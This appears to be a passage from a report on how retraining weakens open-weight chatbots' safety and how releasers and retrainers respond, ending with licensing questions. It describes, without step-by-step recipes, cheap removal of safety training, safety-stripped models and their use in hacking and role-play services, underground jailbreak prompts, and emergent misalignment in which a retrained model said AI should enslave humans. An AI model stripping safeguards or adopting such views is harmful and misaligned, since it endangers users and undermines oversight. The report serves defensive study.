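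Ordinary SFT on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When training was restricted from changing the opening words of answers much, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the quality score for the summaries slipped from 51.7 to 50.1. The restriction hurt mathematics more, with the model solving 37.4% of the problems instead of 41.7%. This is good evidence that the opening words matter for Llama-2, but predictable refusals alone don't make a model fragile. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B began its refusals just as predictably, with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, yet its rate of harmful answers started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after ordinary training.

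Another explanation is that new tasks and safety depend on some of the same weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite earlier work in which removing just 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made a model's safety collapse. In a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should rarely touch so small a part by chance. Springer and colleagues prove that training can drift there anyway. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the best direction for the new task changes as the weights move, and this can bend later updates towards them. If it does, the drift grows at least with the square of the training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the drift:

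loss of safety ≥ constant × λ × γ² × t⁴

Here λ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the new task bends training towards them. Doubling training time makes this minimum loss 16 times as large.

The proof explains how safety could seem stable and then fail quickly, but it applies only early in training and to tasks that bend the updates in this way. Gemma's results suggest the effect can be negligible. The growth must also eventually stop, and Guo and colleagues' Llama model was no worse after 5,000 examples than after 100.

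Choosing training examples that interfere less with safety helped only partly. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful data. After training on the 100 least similar examples, the Llama model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that a retrained model still recognises harmful requests, even if retraining changes its internal representation of them. They translated the activity in each layer into the words it would favour, and found that the retrained model still produced a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. A high figure was close to guaranteed, because the model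 calculates its next word directly from that layer.

The ease of repair is better evidence, since ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. That would be surprising if the model had forgotten what a harmful request looks like, but it fits the idea that retraining mainly changes how the answer begins. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another explanation from earlier research, that models revert towards their pretraining because it used so much more data than safety training.

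### An audit of public models

Laboratory experiments don't show how often retraining unintentionally weakens safety in the models people share. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), a paper from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, audits such models. The researchers began with 2,688 models derived from four small base models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and used keywords to narrow these down to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each model's description explained the task, method, data and safety measures. The researchers picked a varied set of the well-documented models by hand, so the sample isn't random. The main study covers two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B.

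They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts and grouped the results into four scores out of 100. Five benchmarks measure general safety, five measure resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, three measure whether a model answers harmless requests that look suspicious, and two measure knowledge and reasoning. The table compares each model with the official chatbot of its family, and negative numbers mean the model did worse.

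| Model | Purpose | Safety | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B family** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | The original base model | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
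| Abliterated | Deliberate removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −4.9 | +2.6 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Checking other models' safety | +0.5 | −23.0 |
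| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| Average | | +0.7 | −20.1 |

The eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, but much of that loss isn't the result of retraining a safe chatbot. One of the eight is the base model, which never had the chatbot's safety training. Aegis and code-instruct probably didn't either, because their makers seem to have started from the base model. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the weights of both differ from the official chatbot's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model's do, while the other five differ by at most 3.8%. Without the base model and these two, the average loss is 0.9 points, even though the remaining five include a model whose maker removed its refusals on purpose.

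The Qwen group's average safety score did not fall, but only because Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points. That model also answered far fewer harmless requests, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in general. The other three models lost 5.2 points on average, mostly because of Sushi-Coder.

The scores are also imprecise. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. The deliberately altered Llama model lost just 1.9 points, which suggests the tests did not measure all of the change. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests, so a company using a different prompt could see different results.

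The audit gives little support for using internal drift as a warning sign. Han and Takahashi compared the direction of each model's internal pattern for refusing with the official chatbot's, where a score of 1 means no change. Sushi-Coder's direction changed little (0.97), but it lost 13.5 points on safety, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC's changed more (0.71) and it became safer. Across the 12 small models, this measure was only weakly related to the overall change in the four scores.

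### When narrow training makes a model broadly worse

Besides making a model lose its refusals, retraining on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans when asked about humans and AI. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were disturbing, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

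The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The model that showed the effect still refused most harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller open-weight models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad medical advice, among other data. If a clinic retrains a chatbot on dialogues that contain careless or wrong advice, the chatbot could learn medical errors and also begin to behave harmfully on unrelated topics.

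In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI traced the effect partly to an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters. On this account, the model learns to act like someone who would give bad advice, as well as learning the advice itself. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. Guo and colleagues cite another explanation, that narrow training interferes with internal features that safe behavior also depends on. Both explanations could hold, because a pattern for dubious characters could be one of those shared features.

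### What an open pipeline makes possible

Someone who retrains a chatbot with access only to its weights has to guess what safety training it received. If they also have the original training data and code, they can mix the original safety examples into their own data, repeat the safety training afterwards, or redesign it.

Qi and colleagues tested mixing in 2023, though with another team's public safety examples, because OpenAI's were private. They added these to the Alpaca data before training GPT-3.5 Turbo:

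| Safety examples added | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Every mix helped, but none came close to the original 5.5%, and doubling the number of refusals from 500 to 1,000 brought no improvement. Qi and colleagues think this is because OpenAI had used RLHF to make the model safe, while they only gave it refusals to imitate. If they are right, a retrainer may need to repeat the later stages of training, not just add to the SFT data.

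Safety training may also work better if it comes last. Guo and colleagues added their ten safety examples after training on harmless data, and 50 were enough even after 5,000 Alpaca examples. General skills mostly held up, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The two experiments used different models, so the order of training may not explain the difference. A model that refuses everything would also get a rate of 0%, so that result means little without a count of needless refusals.

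The result weakens the argument that a retrainer needs the developer's safety data, since anyone can write ten refusals. Teaching a model when not to refuse is harder and also requires helpful answers to harmless requests that look suspicious. A good public safety dataset saves the retrainer from writing thousands of these borderline cases. Without one, they could end up with a model like Qwen3-1.7B-FC.

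The clinic draws 95,000 examples from a public release, so it would get some safety data if the release contains any. But SFT averages the loss over tokens, so short refusals carry little weight. If 3,000 of the examples were refusals of 100 tokens each, they would make up about 0.1% of the 286.5 million tokens in the mix calculated earlier. The clinic may therefore have to repeat the refusals or add a short round of safety training at the end.

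A retrainer also has to choose the right stage to repeat. DPO weakened the safety behaviour of both OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, so repeating it with the same data could make such a model less safe. Retrainers can use the published checkpoints to find this out before spending money on another run.

A retrainer who has the whole pipeline can also try to make the refusals more durable. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained a model to stop partway through a bad answer, using 256 examples of answers that start to go wrong and then turn into refusals. Retraining on harmless data then did less damage to the model's safety, though its win rate in a comparison of general answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers had to add the examples to the finished Llama-2 chatbot because Meta's pipeline was not public.

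Changing the order of training examples may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained in a staged order resisted unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. This is promising, but a retrainer would still have to test whether the resistance survives new training.

### Filters and patches

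Another approach is to remove risky examples from the new data. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train on all the data. If the resulting model fails a safety test, they calculate how strongly each example pushes the model towards beginning its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" rather than "I". They remove the examples that push hardest towards "Sure" and train again. Scoring the data takes about as much computation as one training pass. Across their experiments, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 6%, with little loss of performance on the intended task.

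Those experiments mixed useful data with harmful data, so the method suits datasets with a few bad or poisoned records. It may help less when all the data is harmless, because filtering can't remove a problem that nearly every example contributes to. Guo and colleagues' model lost most of its refusals even when trained on the examples that should have interfered least.

Patches work on the finished model and need no safety data from the original developer. Han and Takahashi's method starts with the official chatbot. They subtract its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful ones, which gives a direction v, and then change selected weight matrices W in the retrained model:

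W′ = W + λ × v × (vᵀW)

With λ at 0.2, the part of each matrix's output that lies along v grows by 20%, which makes the model more likely to refuse. The same patch fits every model with the same official chatbot, and a retrainer can remove it. Han and Takahashi compared the patch with two earlier methods on the eight Llama models. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and RESTA adds a much larger set of weight changes.

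| Average change in points | SafetyLock | RESTA | Han and Takahashi's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +5.8 | +5.9 | +8.5 |
| Resistance to cyber misuse | +4.6 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | −13.8 | +1.6 | −2.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −6.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock improved safety but led to many more needless refusals, while RESTA improved safety with slightly fewer. Han and Takahashi's patch looks good on this group but reduced helpfulness more in larger models. In models derived from Qwen3.5 27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6. An older way of calculating v did far worse on the small Qwen models, raising resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but lowering the score for harmless requests by 21.8.

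The patch's effect on harmless requests depended on which harmless prompts Han and Takahashi used to calculate the direction. With their usual set, the share of harmless requests that Vikhr-Instruct answered fell by 4.8 points after the patch, but with ordinary Alpaca instructions it rose by 1.2 points. They also took the prompts for calculating the direction from the same benchmarks they used for testing, though with different questions, so the patch may help less with unfamiliar requests.

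### What to check after retraining

A retrainer needs to compare the new chatbot with the checkpoint it started from, because even official chatbots give some harmful answers. Both should use the system prompt that real users will get. The clinic could run these checks:

- Send both models several hundred harmful requests and look at each category separately. With 330 requests, a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% would usually stand out from chance, but a rise from 5% to 7% would not. If the new model gives no harmful answers at all, the clinic can be about 95% confident that its true rate on similar requests is below 1%.
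- Send them just as many harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a parent asking how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous for a toddler. A patch or an extra round of safety training passes only if the chatbot still answers these.
- Repeat both tests in the languages that patients use, since Han and Takahashi cite research in which narrow training weakened safety in several languages.
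- Ask open questions unrelated to medicine, about power, money or relations between people and AI, and read the answers for signs of emergent misalignment.
- Have people read a sample of the answers in every test, including those that the automatic judge passed. In the NICT audit, the judges sometimes recorded a refusal when the answer had begun to explain how to carry out an attack.
- Run everything again after any later change, including a new LoRA adapter or a safety patch. Han and Takahashi's patch lowered the average of the four scores for three of the eight Llama models, although it raised the average for the group.

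## Deliberate removal of safeguards and what releasers can do

Some people deliberately remove a chatbot's refusals, which anyone who holds the weights can do cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot for less than $200 of computing. The result is a safety-stripped model, which keeps most of the original's knowledge and skills but refuses far less often.

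A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a faulty version. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, because every downloaded copy keeps working. Whoever runs a copy can also switch off separate filters that check requests and answers.

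### How many safety-stripped models there are

The most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold a model or dataset. They sorted these with OpenAI's GPT-5, which rejected 30% as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. A similar search of GitHub, a site for sharing code, found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. The researchers classed 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious.

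These figures are rough. Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with a person's, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. The "explicitly malicious" group includes tools for hacking and fraud, but also anything with content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotic fiction. All the other applications were counted as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16% of the total were document-processing tools.

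Even a perfect count of repositories would be a poor measure of harm. One popular model can have dozens of copies, and many copies may have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, for an average of seven each. The survey did not measure crimes or victims, or examine what the same people could have done with other software. It also missed private copies and other hosting sites, so it may understate the number of models.

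Until October 2025, people published about 89 new safety-stripped models a month. Then someone released a program that automates the work, and the rate rose to about 338. But the number of new applications had started to climb months earlier, from around 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to services that made the models easier to install. If that is right, a shortage of models had not been holding application developers back.

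### Evidence of criminal use

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked more closely at what people do with these models. They counted 11,598 on Hugging Face, using a broader definition that includes base models without any safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. Three quarters of the models listed are compressed copies. Unlike 10a Labs, they tested a sample, and the 84 models from the list answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models.

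The researchers then searched directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored chat. They could identify the underlying models for 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model from the list. The most common service was erotic role-play, offered by 37 applications, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and, according to press reports that the study cites, hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

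Two reviewers checked the GitHub candidates by hand and found 229 applications that used the models. They judged 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious purposes, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' figure of 25% comes from a later, larger sample, so there may have been a real increase in hacking tools. The difference could also come from the definitions, or from using a language model instead of human reviewers.

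There is little direct evidence of criminal trade. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of the models and collected 16,106 listings, but only 32 were about the models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other 12 users mostly explained how to build one. Criminals who run a model privately have no reason to advertise it, so the true number of users could be much higher.

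Criminals also misuse closed models. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examines 14 AI services sold on underground markets in 2023. The researchers obtained working samples of nine, and at least four of those ran on OpenAI's own models. They also collected 182 prompts that sellers used to get around the safeguards of public models. One service that took in more than $28,000 in two months was among three that never delivered the access the researchers had paid for, so some of these services are evidently scams.

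### What weights, data and code each add to the risk

The relevant risk for a developer deciding what to publish is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible that would not be possible without it. Each part of a release, such as the training code or a dataset, has its own substitutes.

| Part of the release | What it offers someone who wants to do harm | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
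| Weights | A working model that they could not afford to train | Another open-weight model, or a closed model whose safeguards they get around |
| Safety data | Harmful requests, sometimes with harmful answers, and a clearly marked part of the training to leave out | Requests they write themselves and answers from a safety-stripped model |
| Training code and general data | A tested way to make a model more capable | Public training frameworks and finished models that are already capable |

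The weights matter most because they are by far the most expensive part to replace. Releasing them adds little if the model is no better than others already online, but could add a great deal if it is well ahead of them.

One objection to open pipelines is that they make it easy to leave out the safety training. A retrainer can start from the base model, delete the safety data and get a chatbot that never learned to refuse. But repeating the SFT stage of Rufus-Air alone would cost about $860,000, while altering a finished chatbot costs a few hundred dollars or less. 10a Labs' results also suggest that few people need a pipeline. It counts a model as an original safety-stripped model only if someone deliberately changed an existing model's safety behaviour. More than three quarters of all the repositories it found derive from Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, whose developers publish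 weights without the full post-training data.

A second objection is that safety data contains the material it is meant to guard against. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, for example, contain thousands of harmful requests and answers. People do use public chat data to remove safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 161 datasets without refusals and similar content, at least 36 of which were made by deleting that content from existing datasets. Another 398 datasets contained harmful material. Developers used datasets from these two groups to train 637 of the models on the list, about a fifth of those that aren't compressed copies.

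Keeping safety data private would have prevented little of this. Of the harmful datasets whose origins the study identified, language models wrote 55, another 28 came from websites and role-play services, and 28 were built from other harmful datasets. The datasets without refusals started as ordinary conversations, so to prevent them a developer would also have had to withhold its general chat data, which a clinic or a publisher working in a small language needs most.

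A request for a weapon followed by a refusal gives a malicious reader almost nothing, but a correct, detailed answer could save them money and years of study. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that a public set of documents and test questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it was designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous information. When deciding what to publish, developers should therefore look at the answers more than the topics.

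Critics can also argue that open training code spreads general capability, whatever happens to the safety data. This argument deserves more weight than either objection to the data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible. Most of the trained model's remaining failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. Public recipes for training agents aim to fix these weaknesses. OpenThoughts-Agent became much better at financial research and medical records without training on either, so a similar recipe could plausibly improve hacking.

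Chatbots trained with open recipes, such as Rufus-Air and Snowball, still trail the best open-weight models, so people who want a capable model for hacking would do better to download a finished one. As long as that is true, releasing training code adds little risk. The risk would grow if an open recipe could turn a widely available base model into something better than any chatbot already online.

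### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing refusals works because the model still knows the answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning them. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main phase of training. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged for the final phase and restored the harmless ones. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

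When the filtered models had to answer without a list of options, they did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The researchers then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood all of this training, which was more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining could withstand.

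The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The attack ran for 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $184 at Nebius' rate. Someone who can afford that can probably afford to train for ten times as long. O'Brien and colleagues accept this point but expect that finding high-quality dangerous text to train on would be harder.

Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An additional defence applied after pretraining blocked this, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text. A person who already has the right passage may not gain much from the model, however.
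- It suits precise knowledge better than general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were no more reliably protected against further training than unfiltered ones.
- Some harmful and useful skills are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as defending against it.

Newer experiments suggest that filtering can be strengthened. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting it. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Filtering may also work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining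 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Suppressing knowledge can also make a model less useful, since a clinic would want the medical knowledge that *DETER* suppressed.

Removing only part of the hazardous training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology performance.

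In the best-known commercial attempt, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model fails, but it offset only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

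Moonshot's method also differs from O'Brien and colleagues'. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that it uses the same base as the previous version and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the base model may have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot removed anything, and further training might quickly restore the skill. The two published scores are for the model as Moonshot trained it, so they can't show whether that would happen.

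Developers can filter pretraining data only if they do their own pretraining. Ai2 could do it for Olmo 3 but not for Tülu 3.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that can't change the pretraining can try to make the safety training harder to undo. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this, and they often report that their protected models withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, the protection lasts several hundred steps at most when other teams attack the same models.

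One reason for the difference is that each team chose its own attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had modified to protect them. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, as a persistent attacker might. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%, because a model that complies with every request poses little threat if it has lost the knowledge needed to help.

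All 21 models failed, whether protected or not, with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the result leaves little reason to expect that any current method of this kind would stop a determined person. These methods could still be useful if they make models less likely to lose their safeguards accidentally during ordinary retraining, which is a much easier goal.

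### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects others to alter its model can alter it first and measure what they would get, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

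The biology version beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. The hacking version improved only slightly and solved none of the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded neither version reached "High" in its field.

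The study's errors could go in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they also had fairly little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a well-equipped attacker might get more capability out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The results apply to the methods of 2025, and the weights will stay online as techniques for improving them get better, so a model that passed could fail a similar test two years later.

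Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with comparing a model to other open-weight models. If every developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, small increases can add up to a dangerous model without any single release looking risky. Ten releases that each add 3% would together add about a third. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

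Few developers have reported testing their models with hostile training. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six of the reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only the gpt-oss report described tests with hostile training. None mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages, though some developers may have done these things without reporting them.

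### Holding back some data and releasing in stages

O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. Other researchers require people to apply for access to dangerous material. Such controls are imperfect because an approved user can pass on a copy, but they make it harder to get material that is difficult to recreate. They do much less to restrict ordinary harmful requests, which anyone can write.

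Sensitive training data is harder to withhold when the whole pipeline is open. If a developer publishes its text both before and after filtering, comparing the two versions reveals what it wanted to hold back. To prevent this, it would have to leave out the unfiltered version, publish only a description of the filter, or give the sensitive part only to approved researchers. It would then be harder for outsiders to check what the filter did.

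Safety researchers face the same choice with their own results. Lin and colleagues collected harmful answers from the models in their sample, turned them into a test set for other researchers and planned to publish it. The set is useful for testing filters and judges, but publishing it also makes the harmful answers available.

A developer can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The delay lets a company see how people misuse a model while it can still change the model or cancel the release. But two weeks is a short time to observe misuse, and people who plan to remove the safeguards have good reason to wait for the weights.

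### Enforcement by hosting sites

Hosting sites can delete safety-stripped models, but have done so only to a limited extent. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face relies mainly on user reports and had marked 16.5% of the models on their list as not suitable for all audiences. A third of the models had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

Deleting the original safety-stripped model does little once others have copied it. Acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies has limits too. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of them, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies remain elsewhere. Another mostly converts ordinary models, and only 364 of its more than 26,000 conversions were safety-stripped, so banning it would mainly hurt legitimate users.

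Enforcement could still reduce casual use. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned the same service, which makes models easy to install, while those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models with their safeguards removed powered 30% of the applications. If the convenient services stopped offering such models, skilled users would find them elsewhere, but some less skilled users might not bother.

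Sites would need a better way to identify the models than either survey used. Lin and colleagues' method was accurate on their own labelled examples, but a site that deleted everything on their list would also delete Mistral's base model. Base models have no refusals to remove, and open pipelines depend on them.

### Tiered access or full openness

Toh and Jain argue that the most capable models should not be downloadable. They propose three levels of access, run by public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Models for learning would be as open as possible, including their weights. Models for research and development would require registration, with stricter checks for more capable models. Frontier models would be available only to approved organisations, through services that record who uses them. Each model would be assessed on its abilities, how independently it can act, the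 field it is used in and the evidence that it is safe, and would be assigned the strictest level that any of these factors called for.

Toh and Jain mainly argue that a safety test applies to one version of a model. Once the weights are public, people can strip, merge and repackage them, and nobody tests the results before others use them. A provider that keeps the weights private can respond when it discovers misuse. Toh and Jain don't expect this to prevent all misuse, and they accept that open weights help people protect their privacy, support neglected languages and depend less on a few companies. Most retrainers would keep these benefits, because the small models they use would fall into the lower levels.

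Supporters of openness can reply that such a system works only if nearly every country with a strong developer joins it. Chinese models were the starting point for 38% of the repositories in 10a Labs' survey, and their share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half in recent quarters. A rule in one country would leave its own researchers without models that criminals could download from another. Whoever sets the levels would also gain great power over who may use AI. And criminals have got around closed access, through services built on OpenAI's models. Toh and Jain's answer to this last point is sound, because OpenAI could cut off those services, whereas no one can cut off a downloaded copy.

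One argument for full openness is that it helps safety research. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. They also want developers to publish their methods and evaluations as well as their weights, because research on protecting open models depends on them. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act on them.

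That conclusion is two years old, and models have become far more capable since. The argument that openness helps research also supports only partial openness. Researchers can study filters, refusals and training methods on models well below the frontier, as O'Brien and colleagues did at 6.9 billion parameters, and they need code and ordinary training data far more often than detailed answers about weapons. Frontier weights are harder to do without when researchers are testing whether a protection that works on a small model also works on a large one. Approved access could meet some of that need, provided the developer or regulator granting it does not also decide which results the researchers may publish.

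## Licences and laws for releasers and retrainers

An open pipeline usually has separate licences for its code, data and weights, and conditions from all of them can apply to a retrained chatbot. If a commercial model wrote part of the training data, that model's terms of use may also matter. Public law adds duties that no licence can waive, such as those on handling patients' data.

### One stack of licences

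Suppose the invented clinic takes the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, trains it with Ai2's code, and draws its 95,000 extra examples from Tülu 3's SFT data.

| Part | Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep the notices and mark changed files when passing on the code |
| SFT data | ODC-BY for the collection, other licences for its parts | Not for every part | Credit the source and follow each part's own licence |
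| Weights | Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License | Yes, with exceptions | Pass on the licence, credit and name Llama, follow Meta's use policy |

The code is legally the simplest part. The Apache licence's conditions don't apply to a chatbot trained with the code, because the chatbot's weights are not a copy of it.

Meta's conditions carry over to Tülu 3 because it is a modified version of Llama 3.1. Anyone who distributes such a model has to display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama", so Ai2 calls this one Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission. Meta's use policy also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. A clinic whose nurses check every draft the chatbot writes is probably safe, but a company selling the same chatbot as an automatic doctor might not be.

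The data is the hardest part to license because ODC-BY covers the collection as a database and doesn't change the rights in each text. On the dataset's page, Ai2 warns that some portions are non-commercial. One of these is No Robots, a set of 9,500 human-written demonstrations that makes up about 1% of the 939,344 examples.

Leaving No Robots out of its own mix would not solve the clinic's problem, because the SFT checkpoint was already trained on it. The clinic could go back to the Llama base model and repeat the SFT without the non-commercial parts. On the earlier cost assumptions, the computing would cost roughly $400 to $12,000. The clinic could do this only because Ai2 published the data and labelled its parts. Someone who retrains a weights-only release can't tell whether the developer used non-commercial data.

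The law is unsettled on whether the clinic needs to do this. A Creative Commons non-commercial licence binds only people who need the copyright holder's permission. If training counts as fair use in the United States, or falls under the European exception for text and data mining, the non-commercial condition does not apply. US trial courts reached different results on different facts in 2025. A judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. A judge in Delaware rejected the same defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The Delaware case is more worrying for a retrainer who uses a rival's material to compete with that rival.

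Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. The facts differed, and releasing a chatbot that can reproduce its training examples is legally riskier than releasing one that has only learned their style.

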